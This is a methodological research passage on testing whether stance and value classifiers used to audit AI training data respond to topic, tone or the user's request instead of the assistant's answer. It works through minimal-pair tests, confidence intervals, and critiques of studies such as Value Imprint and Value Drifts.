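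Two other studies suggest that adding definitions or examples to a prompt has limited effect. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, and no system reliably agreed with annotators from those communities. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) found that language models relied on keywords to judge ableist speech, while people looked for the speaker's intent. The models were given 58 examples that described autism as a "deficit" or "illness" and that people had labelled anti-autistic, but they still classified such descriptions as non-ableist.

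Whether a slur is reclaimed depends partly on who is speaking, which the post may not reveal, whereas counterspeech usually makes its rejection of a claim clear in the text. Most of the seven records above are more like counterspeech, because the request shows that the assistant was writing what it was asked to write or playing a part. A prompt that explains the distinction could therefore help, if the annotator sees the request and knows which speaker to label.

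### Requests that imply a side

Seeing the request brings a different risk, because its wording can suggest a position nobody intended. Chalkidis compared three kinds of request on six topics, including climate change, immigration and the war in Ukraine. The real requests came from chat logs. The templated ones inserted a fixed phrase into a frame such as "What is your opinion on X?" Claude Opus 4.8 generated the third kind, using real requests as examples. Three people judged which requests a real person might have typed. They ranked the generated requests about level with the real ones and the templated ones lower, though they often gave ties and agreed only weakly with one another.

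Two people and two language models then labelled 150 requests, 50 of each kind. Chalkidis compared their answers with the intended labels using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Requests | Topic, people | Topic, models | Stance, people | Stance, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Templated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
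| Generated | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Annotators agreed perfectly on the topic of the templated requests, since the filler names it, but these requests had the lowest agreement between annotators and the intended stance. This was mainly because a filler has to name the topic and be grammatical in every frame, and phrases that do both tend to imply a side. Annotators took "the severity of climate change" to endorse the view that it is severe, although one can ask how severe something is without assuming that it is severe. They also took phrases that named one country's invasion or strikes as siding against that country. They weren't obviously wrong, since "invasion" does carry a judgement for many readers. The lower κ may therefore reflect errors in the intended labels as much as misreadings by annotators.

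Some of the generated requests, by contrast, referred to "the war" without naming one, which lowered agreement on topic, especially for the models. Real conversations probably leave the subject unnamed often too, because follow-up questions rarely repeat it. Stance was clearest in the generated requests, but Claude had been told to make the one-sided ones unambiguous. A classifier validated only on requests like these would probably do worse on real ones, as the human annotators did.

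People also struggled to say what kind of answer a real request called for. Their agreement (κ) was 0.97 for writing requests, 0.40 for information and 0.27 for opinions. In most errors, they mistook a request for a judgement, such as whether mass immigration benefits the host country, for a request for facts. An annotator who makes this mistake may read the assistant's opinion as a neutral report.

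The fillers also affected the labels on answers. Chalkidis removed the most suggestive fillers and put supposedly neutral questions about climate change to GPT 5.4 mini. Its answers to templated requests for information averaged 1.63 points towards urgent action, compared with 0.39 for generated requests. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task with a neutral request, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 for templated requests and 0.07 for generated ones. With Grok 4.3, the figures were 0.36 and 0.05.

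Chalkidis infers that the models treated the fillers as leading questions. That is plausible, but the language models that rated the answers were given the requests too. They were instructed to ignore any one-sidedness in the request, but the study compared their ratings only with one another, not with human ratings, so some of the shift may have come from the labelling. In a dataset built from templates, either kind of error would recur wherever the same filler appeared.

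## How can a classifier be tested for topic and tone confounds?

The most direct way to test whether a classifier responds to topic or tone is to change one property of a text at a time and see whether the label changes. Most of the studies described so far compared existing texts instead. By editing texts, a researcher can change the tone while keeping the position, or reverse the position while keeping the tone. The five texts on assisted dying are a small version of such a test. A usable one needs a few hundred texts, and people have to check that each edit changed only what it was meant to change.

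### A test in five steps

1. Choose targets that the dataset covers, and phrase each as a claim. The usual side should differ between targets, because a classifier that tends to answer "against" would look accurate on a set of unpopular claims.
2. Write or edit texts in minimal pairs. A stance pair takes opposite positions in the same tone, and a tone pair takes the same position in a calm and an emotional tone. Add mention-only texts, some calm and some emotional, and neutral texts on unrelated subjects for comparison.
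3. Ask several people who don't know the intended labels to judge the stance and tone of each text separately. Rewrite or discard any pair in which the wrong property changed.
4. Run the classifier with the same target wording, instructions and settings as in the real audit. Run an LLM annotator several times on each text, since its answers can vary.
5. Calculate how often labels change when stance flips, how often they change when only tone changes (tone leakage), and how often mention-only texts get a "for" or "against" label (topic leakage). Report a confidence interval for each rate.

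Researchers should finish the edits before they look at any of the classifier's labels. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) warn in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that people who watch a model's output while editing will skew their edits towards that model's weaknesses.

In instruction data, the edits normally go in the assistant's answer, and the request stays the same. In a separate set, the answer can stay the same while the request is edited to make the user angrier or reverse the user's opinion. A label meant to describe the assistant shouldn't change in that set. For a value classifier, value direction replaces stance, and the mention-only texts are about the value's usual subject, like the sentence about the border patrol's green uniforms.

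### Edits that reverse or preserve meaning

In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) applied six kinds of edit to 239 policy statements and asked four small open models how far they agreed with each version. The same kinds of edit would suit a classifier test. The table illustrates them with the invented statement "Parliament should support assisted dying."

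| Edit | Effect on meaning | Example | Valid rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | reverses | Parliament should not support assisted dying. | 239 |
| Opposite word | reverses | Parliament should oppose assisted dying. | 239 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | preserves | Assisted dying should be supported by Parliament. | 194 |
| "It is" construction | preserves | It is assisted dying that Parliament should support. | 236 |
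| "What" construction | preserves | What Parliament should support is assisted dying. | 238 |
| Verb replaced by verb and noun | preserves | Parliament should give support to assisted dying. | 122 |

The edits that reverse meaning can supply stance pairs, and those that preserve it can show how often labels change when the meaning hasn't. A researcher needs this baseline before attributing label changes to tone. Changes in grammar alone noticeably shifted the models' opinions. The four meaning-preserving edits typically moved Gemma 3 4B's answers by 0.63 to 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, while repeating the same question moved them by 0.24 to 0.42 points. The shifts may differ in size for annotators, because the models were giving their own opinions rather than labeling someone else's text.

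A language model wrote the meaning-preserving versions and the researchers validated them by hand, but the researchers acknowledge that small changes of meaning may remain. For example, "It is assisted dying that Parliament should support" suggests that Parliament shouldn't support something else.

Negating a stance doesn't always produce the opposite stance. A parliament that doesn't support assisted dying may be neutral about it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) discusses the same problem in its pairs of moral proposals, where rejecting "they should not do it" doesn't commit anyone to "they should do it". The "against" text in a stance pair should therefore clearly oppose the target claim, and the human readers should confirm that it does.

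### Edits that change only the tone

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) provides a good model for tone edits. Chen and Eger collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, many from parliamentary debates. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was emotional and the other plain. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the plain one to be more emotional, without changing the information. If an automatic emotion classifier didn't give the rewrite the intended label, GPT-4o tried again, up to five times.

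They then ran manipulation checks, which psychologists use to confirm that an experiment changed what it was meant to change. To check content, three crowdworkers compared each of 50 rewrites with its original. The average score was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences and 5 meant that only style or tone differed. To check tone, five people judged which of two arguments evoked stronger emotions. These judges compared versions of the two different arguments in a pair, never an argument with its own rewrite. In all five datasets, the more emotional versions scored higher overall.

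A classifier test needs a stricter check on content. Even with an average of 4.5, a few rewrites may have changed the position, and in a test with 200 tone pairs, ten such rewrites could add 5 percentage points to tone leakage. People should therefore check every pair and record whether the position stayed the same.

Judging tone also takes several readers. In Chen and Eger's study, all five annotators gave the same answer on at most 16% of the comparisons, although a majority usually agreed. The researchers excluded answers from the 38% of crowdworkers who failed at least two of three attention checks. The study also treated emotion as a single quantity. A stance test should measure anger and joy separately, because a classifier may associate anger with opposition and joy with support, and pooling them could hide the direction of the error.

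### A worked example

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 200 stance pairs, 200 tone pairs and 200 mention-only texts. The classifier labels the two texts differently in 160 of the stance pairs and 50 of the tone pairs, and it labels 30 of the mention-only texts "for" or "against".

| Rate | Count | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that change when stance flips | 160 of 200 | 80% | 73.9% to 85.0% |
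| Tone leakage | 50 of 200 | 25% | 19.5% to 31.4% |
| Topic leakage | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10.7% to 20.6% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for proportions. For *k* cases out of *n*, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

[ *k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √( *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4 ) ] / (*n* + *z*²).

For tone leakage this gives (51.92 ± 12.16) / 203.84, or 19.5% and 31.4%.

It helps to compare these rates with those of very simple classifiers. The figures in the table hold if half of the mention-only texts are angry and the tone pairs contrast angry and calm texts.

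| Classifier | Changes when stance flips | Tone leakage | Topic leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads stance perfectly | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Labels everything on the topic "for" | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Labels angry texts "against" and calm ones "neither" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "neither" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Picks one of three labels at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Worked example | 80% | 25% | 15% |

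The classifier in the example uses the position, since its labels change far more often when stance flips than when tone does. But the 80% is weaker evidence than it seems, because random labels would change 67% of the time. A change from "for" to "neither" also counts, even though "neither" is the wrong label. The researcher should therefore report how often both labels in a stance pair are correct, which would be 11% for random labels. In the 40 stance pairs where the label didn't change, the classifier gave opposite positions the same label, so at least 40 of its 400 labels on the stance pairs are wrong.

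A tone leakage of 25% is high enough to matter in an audit. If one dataset is angrier than another, a classifier like this could show a difference in stance where there is none. Whether it does depends on which way the labels move. If the angrier text's label moves towards "against" in 45 of the 50 changed pairs, the classifier will overstate opposition in angry data. If the changes split evenly between "for" and "against", they mostly add noise.

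Some of the 50 changes may have nothing to do with tone. If neutral rewording changes the label in 20 of 200 pairs, tone probably accounts for nearer 15 percentage points than 25. The neutral texts on unrelated subjects provide a similar control for topic leakage. If the classifier gives 28 of 200 such texts a position on assisted dying, it assigns positions almost regardless of subject, and the 15% is weak evidence of topic leakage.

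The intervals also assume that the pairs are independent. But a researcher might use 20 targets with ten pairs each, and results for the same target tend to be similar. With a correlation of 0.1 between pairs on the same target, the 200 pairs would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval for tone leakage would widen to roughly 18% to 34%. Resampling whole targets instead of individual pairs accounts for this correlation. Targets are also hard to compare on so few texts. With 5 changes in 20 tone pairs on one target, the interval runs from 11% to 47%.

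### Cheaper checks on existing data

Editing and checking hundreds of texts takes time, so researchers may want to begin with checks that need only labelled data.

A target-blind baseline is a classifier trained without seeing the target. A high score, like the one on the original merger tweets, reveals a weakness in the test data but doesn't show which cues the classifier being tested uses. Commercial LLM annotators are hard to retrain without the target, but researchers can test them by supplying a target unrelated to the text. The correct label is then "neither", and any other answer is an error.

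A prompt-only baseline is a classifier trained to predict the stance of an answer from the request alone. A high score could mean that answers mostly do what users ask, or that the labels describe the request instead of the answer. To tell which, the researcher can give the full classifier the same request with two answers that take opposite stances. Preference pairs are useful for this test because a prompt-only baseline has to give both answers the same label.

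Measuring accuracy within one topic removes the advantage a classifier gets from knowing which stance is more common on each topic. On atheism in the SemEval-2016 test set, for instance, always answering "against" would be 73% accurate, so a classifier's accuracy should be compared with that figure. The check should also report recall for each stance, which can show whether the classifier is assuming the more common one. It can't rule out tone as a confound, because supporters and opponents of the same policy may still write in different tones.

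Researchers can also test whether a classifier is less accurate when a text's sentiment doesn't match its stance. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection*, did this on VAST, their dataset of newspaper comments. They used a sentiment lexicon to count the positive and negative words in each comment. Among supportive comments, 80% had more positive than negative words, but only 41% of opposing comments had more negative than positive words. They tested a BERT model that reads the comment and topic together, and their own model, TGA Net, which also groups related topics.

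| Model | Supportive, mostly positive words | Supportive, mostly negative words | Opposing, mostly negative words | Opposing, mostly positive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| TGA Net | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Both models had an F1 that was 5 to 10 points lower on comments whose sentiment and stance disagreed. Reliance on sentiment would produce this drop, but these comments may also be harder in other ways, for example because they contain more sarcasm.

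Positive controls test whether a classifier misses real differences in stance. A classifier that always answers "neither" has no topic or tone leakage, but it also finds no difference in stance between any two datasets. Before reporting that chosen and rejected answers take the same positions, a researcher should show that the classifier finds a difference in pairs that are known to differ. The controlled pairs in *Value Drifts* could serve this purpose. Passing this test shows only that the classifier can detect a difference of that size. Detecting an obvious difference between two campaign leaflets is weak evidence that it would detect a slight one between two polite answers.

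### Why two LLM annotators can agree and both be wrong

Many researchers validate an LLM annotator by checking whether another model gives the same labels. This check can't reveal a confound that both models share. If both label the same 30 of the 200 mention-only texts "against" and the other 170 "neither", each has a topic leakage of 15%, but they agree perfectly, so Cohen's κ is 1. This statistic corrects only for the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label, not for shared errors.

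Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text and often receive the same instructions. Elkins and Chun found an example when they asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals in moral dilemmas. The models had to answer "agree" or "disagree", and human coding of a sample showed that this format overcounted real endorsement by 38%. An LLM judge could have been a cheaper substitute for the human coders, but it also turned abstentions and hedged answers into clear verdicts, so its agreement with the forced answers would have looked like confirmation. The human coders found the problem because they had categories for abstaining.

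Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement because it sets a lower limit on their errors. If two models label 12% of the texts differently, and only one label per text can be correct, their average error rate is at least 6%. Agreement sets no upper limit on errors, so the labels still need checking against human judgements or edits whose effect is known.

### Results from earlier test sets

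Gardner and colleagues developed contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually to change the correct label. They measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model labels the original and every edited version correctly. One of their ten datasets, PERSPECTRUM, pairs a claim for debate with an argument for or against it. They reversed the claim and left the argument unchanged, so an argument against wearing school uniforms counted as an argument in favour of banning them.

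A RoBERTa model correctly labeled 90.3% of the original test examples and 85.7% of the 217 edited ones. It labeled both versions correctly in 78.8% of the pairs, a measure called consistency. If the 217 originals were as easy as the rest of the test set, the model gave the same label to opposite claims in about 18% of the pairs, close to the 20% in the worked example. People scored 91.5% on the originals and 90.3% on the edited versions, so the edits didn't make the examples much harder to understand. Each edited example took about three minutes to write and check, or roughly 11 hours for the whole set.

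Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SSR*, built six challenge sets to test whether stance models trained on SemEval-2016 tweets had learned the task. They evaluated nine models, including one BERT model given the target and one not given it. The scores below are F1 averaged over "favour" and "against", except on the replaced targets, where every correct label is "none", so that score must use a different measure.

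| Test set | How they made it | Size | BERT, no target | BERT, with target | Best of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The usual test tweets | 1,249 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Tweet-only failures | Test tweets that three target-blind models got wrong | 319 | 73.9 | 85.6 | 96.5 |
| No strong cues | Test tweets without the 200 features most associated with each stance | 403 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 61.3 |
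| Indirect opinions | Test tweets that mention the target indirectly or not at all | 425 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| New target | Tweets about Donald Trump, who wasn't a target in training | 707 | 11.4 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| Replaced target | Test tweets with an unrelated target | 3,978 | 32.0 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| Negated target | Test tweets with the opposite target | 1,249 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The last two sets are the most useful for detecting confounds because they change only the target, not the tweet. When the target was replaced, BERT often still reported a stance. It labelled a tweet mocking Hillary Clinton over her deleted emails "against" Clinton, but also "against" atheism and "against" the feminist movement. When the target is negated, a model that keeps its old label will be wrong wherever it used to be right. BERT scored no better with the target than without it, which suggests that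 it largely ignored the negation. Part of the failure may be due to wording, since Yuan and colleagues negated people's names by putting "NOT" in front of them, and "NOT Hillary Clinton" is an unnatural target.

The tweet-only failures are hard to interpret. Three models that weren't shown the target had got all of these tweets wrong, but a fourth, which differed only in its random starting point, scored higher on them than on the full test set. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that failures don't carry over from one training run to another. The set is therefore also a poor test of whether a model needs the target.

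Allaway and McKeown tested tone more directly by changing the sentiment of comments in VAST. They replaced sentiment words at random with synonyms of the opposite sentiment until a mostly positive comment became mostly negative, or the reverse. A model that relies on sentiment should do worse when the new words conflict with the stance and better when they match it.

| Stance and swap | Expected change | BERT, F1 before and after | TGA Net, F1 before and after |
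|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive, positive to negative | fall | 0.71 to 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.67 |
| Supportive, negative to positive | rise | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.70 |
| Opposing, positive to negative | rise | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Opposing, negative to positive | fall | 0.75 to 0.71 | 0.75 to 0.74 |

BERT's score moved in the expected direction all four times, and TGA Net's did so three times. The paper concludes that TGA Net relies less on sentiment. The evidence for this is weak, because TGA Net's 7-point drop was the largest change in the test, and its scores moved an average of 2.75 points in the expected direction, compared with 3.25 for BERT. The earlier comparison of existing comments found larger gaps for TGA Net, which is evidence against the conclusion. When two such checks disagree, the one that edits texts is usually better evidence about cause, provided the edits are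 sound.

Allaway and McKeown acknowledge that these edits have problems. In a comment about guns on campus, replacing "terrible" with "tremendous" produced the claim that a student with a gun might save someone from something tremendous. Label changes can also cancel out in F1. If 20 labels become wrong and 20 others become right, F1 may hardly move, whereas tone leakage would count all 40 changes.

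### What if an edit changes more than one thing?

The main objection to minimal pairs is that edits rarely change only one property, as with "disgrace" in the assisted dying example. A language model asked to make an answer angrier may also shorten it, drop a qualification or use phrases that only language models use. Any of these side effects might change the label. Edited text can also be so unnatural that results on it don't apply to real data.

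Human readers can check whether changing a text's tone also changed its stance. If readers who each see only one version of a pair assign the same stance to both versions, a change in the classifier's label is hard to defend, even if some wording changed along with the tone. Readers are less likely to notice differences in length or style, but a classifier may still respond to them.

*RATE* (2024) describes a way to deal with changes that readers miss. It concerns reward models, which score answers during training. Rewriting an answer to change its sentiment also changes other things that affect the score, so the method rewrites the text a second time to restore the original sentiment. It then compares the text after one rewrite with the text after two, so that both carry traces of rewriting. In a stance test, a calm answer would become angry and then calm again. If the label of the twice-rewritten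 answer differs from that of the original, rewriting itself has affected the classifier. The method works only if both rewrites introduce similar side effects, which is more likely when the same model does both.

To keep test texts natural, it is best to edit real records from the dataset and have people judge whether the results are believable. The PERSPECTRUM results show that edited examples can be almost as easy for people as the originals. Checks on unedited data also help, because a classifier that fails both on edited texts and on natural texts where sentiment and stance disagree probably relies on tone.

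Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it has learned the task, because nobody can write every relevant variation. For example, a classifier with 2% tone leakage on angry texts might still respond to sarcasm or excessive politeness.

The objection remains strongest where the emotion is about the target. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by directing the emotion at something else, for example by writing a text in which a supporter of assisted dying is furious about how long the debate has taken. If the label then changes from "for" to "against", the classifier has made a mistake.

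## Do labels on published instruction datasets describe the answer or the question?

Two audits of instruction data give enough detail to check whether their labels describe what the assistant wrote. *Value Imprint* (Obi and colleagues, 2024) labelled preference data for values, but its labels may largely describe the user's request. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia and colleagues, posted in October 2025 and later revised) includes a positive control that rules out the extreme form of this problem. However, some of its targets are ambiguous, and the same model labels both the training data and the trained models' answers.

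### One value per conversation

Obi and colleagues derived seven categories of value from 120 articles, mostly in philosophy and ethics journals. Five annotators used them to label 6,501 randomly sampled records from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Each record contained a user's request and an assistant's answer, and annotators gave the record the one value they thought dominant. They agreed well on the 200 records that all five labelled (Krippendorff's α was 0.85).

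The researchers then trained RoBERTa on 80% of the annotated records and tested it on the rest. The table's last column describes a request from one of the examples given for each value.

| Value | Share of annotated records | F1 | A request in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 37.0% | 0.831 | Where can I get a flu vaccination? |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 30.7% | 0.815 | Which military branch has the most personnel? |
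| Duty/Accountability | 9.5% | 0.813 | The user wants to rob a dentist |
| Civility/Tolerance | 7.6% | 0.808 | The user compares Latinos to animals |
| Empathy/Helpfulness | 6.1% | 0.629 | Can you help with my anxiety around people? |
| Well-being/Peace | 5.9% | 0.649 | How can I lose ten pounds quickly? |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | 3.1% | 0.883 | How can I buy a slave? |

Someone who saw only these requests could probably guess most of the labels, partly because several of the label definitions describe what a user wants. Information Seeking includes asking for directions to the airport, Wisdom/Knowledge includes wanting to understand how rain forms, and Empathy/Helpfulness includes users who want the assistant to empathise with them.

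Two records share the label Justice, although the assistant defends that value much more clearly in one than in the other. In the first, a user asks, "How can I go about purchasing a slave to do my bidding?" and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" The request concerns a grave violation of human rights, but the answer hardly defends those rights. In the second, the assistant tells a user that hitting a dog is illegal and that there are reasons to think it wrong.

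A record can get a value label even when the answer works against that value. In one example, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggests redefining the word "woman". Obi and colleagues criticise this answer as unethical and warn that it was the chosen one, but they still count the record under Civility/Tolerance. The label therefore shows that the value is at issue, but not whether the answer supports or opposes it.

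The F1 scores are consistent with labels that follow the subject of the request. Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores for Empathy/Helpfulness and Well-being/Peace to a shortage of examples, but Justice has the highest score with about half as many examples as either. Requests about slavery or cruelty to animals may have more distinctive vocabulary, while a request about anxiety could fit either of the two lowest-scoring categories.

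The Justice score is also uncertain, since the test set would have contained only about 40 Justice records, and it fits poorly with the results on the full dataset. Annotators assigned Justice to 3.12% of a random sample, but the classifier assigned it to only 1.76% of the full dataset. If the annotators' rate holds across the full dataset, the classifier found at most 56% of the Justice records, so its F1 there can't exceed 0.72. Either the sample wasn't representative or the classifier did worse on the full dataset than on the test set.

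Obi and colleagues later had people evaluate 500 of the classifier's labels, and the evaluators judged 84% correct. This doesn't settle whether the labels describe the answer. If the evaluators used the same definitions, they would have accepted a label that described the request.

### Equal shares in chosen and rejected answers

Obi and colleagues used the classifier on all of HH-RLHF, Alpaca GPT-4-LLM and WebGPT Comparisons. They reported the chosen and rejected sides of HH-RLHF separately. Alpaca GPT-4-LLM contains instructions with answers from GPT-4. OpenAI collected WebGPT Comparisons for a model that answers questions by browsing the web.

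| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | Alpaca GPT-4 | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 66.56% | 78.17% |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 26.45% | 5.67% |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.17% | 0.04% |

The chosen and rejected shares are very close. A classifier that relied mainly on the request would produce this result, because both answers in a preference pair respond to the same request. If the label depended only on the request, both answers in every pair would get the same label and the totals would be identical. The small differences in the table could come from pairs where the answer changed the label.

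The classifier's input limit makes this more likely. It read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 95 English words, and software for such models normally keeps the beginning of a text and drops the rest. Many HH-RLHF records contain several turns of conversation before the two answers diverge. When the shared part fills the limit, the classifier receives the same text for both sides and must give them the same label.

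Obi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which rests only on the design of their study. Alternatively, the chosen and rejected answers may really express similar values. A language model wrote both answers to each prompt, so two answers to a question about flu vaccinations will probably both provide information. The annotators may have preferred one because it was clearer or more accurate. In that case, the shares could be almost equal even if the classifier used the full text of the answers.

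Equal totals also don't show that the labels match within pairs. For a given value, let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the label, and *c* the number in which only the rejected answer has it. With *n* pairs, the difference between the two shares is

(*b* − *c*) / *n*.

HH-RLHF has 169,352 pairs, so the difference of 0.13 percentage points for Wisdom/Knowledge means that *b* exceeds *c* by about 220. The number of pairs with different labels, *b* + *c*, could be anywhere from about 220 to about 114,000. If it were high, the two answers in a pair would often have different labels, but the annotators would have had no consistent preference for either kind.

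A researcher could settle much of this with the released data. Obi and colleagues published the labels for the chosen and rejected answers in separate files, so the researcher could match them up and count the pairs with different labels. The researcher could also train a baseline on only the prompts from the 6,501 annotated records. If it scored about as well as the original classifier, the answers would be adding little to the labels.

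A prompt-only baseline could score well even if the labels describe the answer, because the request partly determines what the answer contains. The most informative pairs contain one answer that helps with a harmful request and one that refuses it. If both answers nearly always get the same label, the labels describe the question.

The comparison between datasets has the same weakness. Justice's 0.04% share of WebGPT is about eight of its 19,578 records. Obi and colleagues conclude that prosocial and democratic values are underrepresented, and worry that models trained on such data may be poor at ethical reasoning. But the low share may only mean that few of WebGPT's questions were about rights. Allowing only one value per record lowers the share further. For instance, an answer that explains how to divide an inheritance fairly could be labeled Information Seeking because the user wanted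 practical help.

Obi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a dominant value is subjective, and they ask users to treat the labels as pointers rather than absolutes. This is good advice, especially for comparisons between chosen and rejected answers.

### Stance in WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues labelled stance on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They started with 50 questions per topic, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written to chatbots. A language model converted each question and each dataset record into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The researchers retrieved the records whose cosine similarity to a question was at least 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. GPT-4o then labelled each retrieved record as supporting, opposing or neutral toward the matching question's topic.

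The retrieval step selects records by subject. Bhatia and colleagues removed purely factual questions from their list, but a similarity search can still retrieve such questions. For example, a request for the current immigration rate resembles a question about whether to reduce immigration. The retrieved records may therefore include many texts that mention a topic without taking a stance on it, and the stance profile depends on whether GPT-4o labels these texts "neutral".

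In WildChat, 72.3% of the retrieved records were labelled neutral. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of these and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. If the sample is representative, about 45% of all retrieved records were refusals, 27% were balanced and 28% took a side. The researchers attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which they identify as the source of WildChat's answers.

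The Llama model that became more neutral about immigration after training on WildChat may therefore mostly have learned to decline questions about it. Sorting its neutral answers into refusals and balanced answers would show whether it did.

GPT-4o labelled 67% of the retrieved Alpaca records supportive. Bhatia and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that machine-written data tend to be overly agreeable. The wording of the topics may also contribute, since GPT-4o judged support for topics such as "climate change action", "work-life balance and fair labor rights" and "gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights". A task asking for five ways to reduce emissions presupposes that reducing them is desirable, so a record can look supportive because of its instruction even if the answer is just a list.

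The instructions given to GPT-4o make this more likely. It had to give the stance of the response when labelling trained models' answers, but the stance of the whole conversation when labelling dataset records. In the earlier example, where a user calls legalising assisted dying a disgrace and the assistant defends it, the conversation as a whole has no clear correct label. A dataset's profile therefore combines users' positions with assistants' positions, while a trained model's profile is supposed to cover only its answers.

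The reported checks cover only the answers of trained models. The 92% agreement with people is based on 100 of these answers (95% confidence interval 85% to 96%). Bhatia and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 model answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 93.4%. These are good results for labelling answers, although the two models may share errors. Neither check measured GPT-4o's accuracy on whole conversations in WildChat or Alpaca, which were labelled under a different instruction.

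### A positive control for preference pairs

Bhatia and colleagues also compared the chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF and in UltraFeedback, a collection in which ratings on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty determine the preferred answer. For each retrieved pair, they calculated the Euclidean distance between the two stance distributions. If *p* is the distribution for the chosen answer and *q* the one for the rejected answer, the distance is

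*d* = √[ (*p*ₛᵤₚₚₒᵣₜ − *q*ₛᵤₚₚₒᵣₜ)² + (*p*ₙₑᵤₜᵣₐₗ − *q*ₙₑᵤₜᵣₐₗ)² + (*p*ₒₚₚₒₛₑ − *q*ₒₚₚₒₛₑ)² ].

The distance between two answers' stance distributions is 0 when the distributions are identical and about 1.41 when one answer certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it. Most pairs in both collections had a very small distance. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the answers in a pair differ mainly in length, tone and style.

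Since GPT-4o judged the whole conversation, the shared request could have reduced these distances. If GPT-4o gave the request a weight of *w* and the answer a weight of 1 − *w*, the request would contribute the same amount to both distributions and cancel out, so the measured distance would be 1 − *w* times the distance between the answers alone. With equal weights, every measured distance would be half its true size.

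To test whether larger differences between answers would show up in GPT-4o's labels, Bhatia and colleagues built controlled pairs. They took 9,453 prompts related to their topics from the same two collections and had the language model Qwen 2.5 write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They read 100 pairs and found that the answers followed the instructions. In most pairs, GPT-4o gave the two answers very different labels.

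This is good evidence against the objection that the judge reads only the question. Both answers in each controlled pair respond to the same request, as in the ordinary pairs, so a judge that ignored the answers would have found no difference. *Value Imprint* has no comparable test, so its equal shares are harder to interpret.

However, the controlled answers are unusually easy to tell apart. Qwen was instructed to hold "a strong support/opposition" for a value and to reflect it clearly in every response. One published example, about reproductive rights, includes the phrase "Pro-choice advocates, like myself". Another, about the death penalty, includes "which I strongly oppose". Two ordinary answers are more likely to differ in what they emphasise or leave out, and the control doesn't show whether GPT-4o would detect those differences.

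One published pair about fighting climate change is closer to this harder case. The supportive answer lists strategies, while the opposing one warns about job losses and recommends a balanced approach. A judge could reasonably call the opposing answer neutral. We would learn more about ordinary data from separate results for pairs like this than from results for pairs in which the assistant announces its view.

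The control also does not rule out tone as a confound. If the opposing answers tend to sound more negative, a judge that responds to tone could tell them apart without recognising the position. Controlled pairs with the same tone in both answers would remove this confound.

### Do wider gaps change models more?

Bhatia and colleagues trained models on the controlled pairs with three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO) to test whether small differences in stance explain why preference training usually changes so little. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer rose after training on UltraFeedback and after training on the controlled pairs with the supportive answer marked as chosen. The controlled-pair figures are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model already fine-tuned on WildChat, and the UltraFeedback figures appear to be for the same model.

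| Topic | Training data | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Abortion | Controlled pairs | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Immigration | UltraFeedback | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Immigration | Controlled pairs | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Climate change | UltraFeedback | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Climate change | Controlled pairs | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The DPO results fit the argument well. The controlled pairs produced large changes on all three topics, and UltraFeedback produced almost none. The PPO and SimPO results fit less well, because UltraFeedback changed the model more than the controlled pairs did on every topic with PPO, and on immigration and climate change with SimPO. Changes of 0.20 and 0.27 are also hard to call minimal, given that the rise in neutral answers about immigration after training on WildChat was 0.38.

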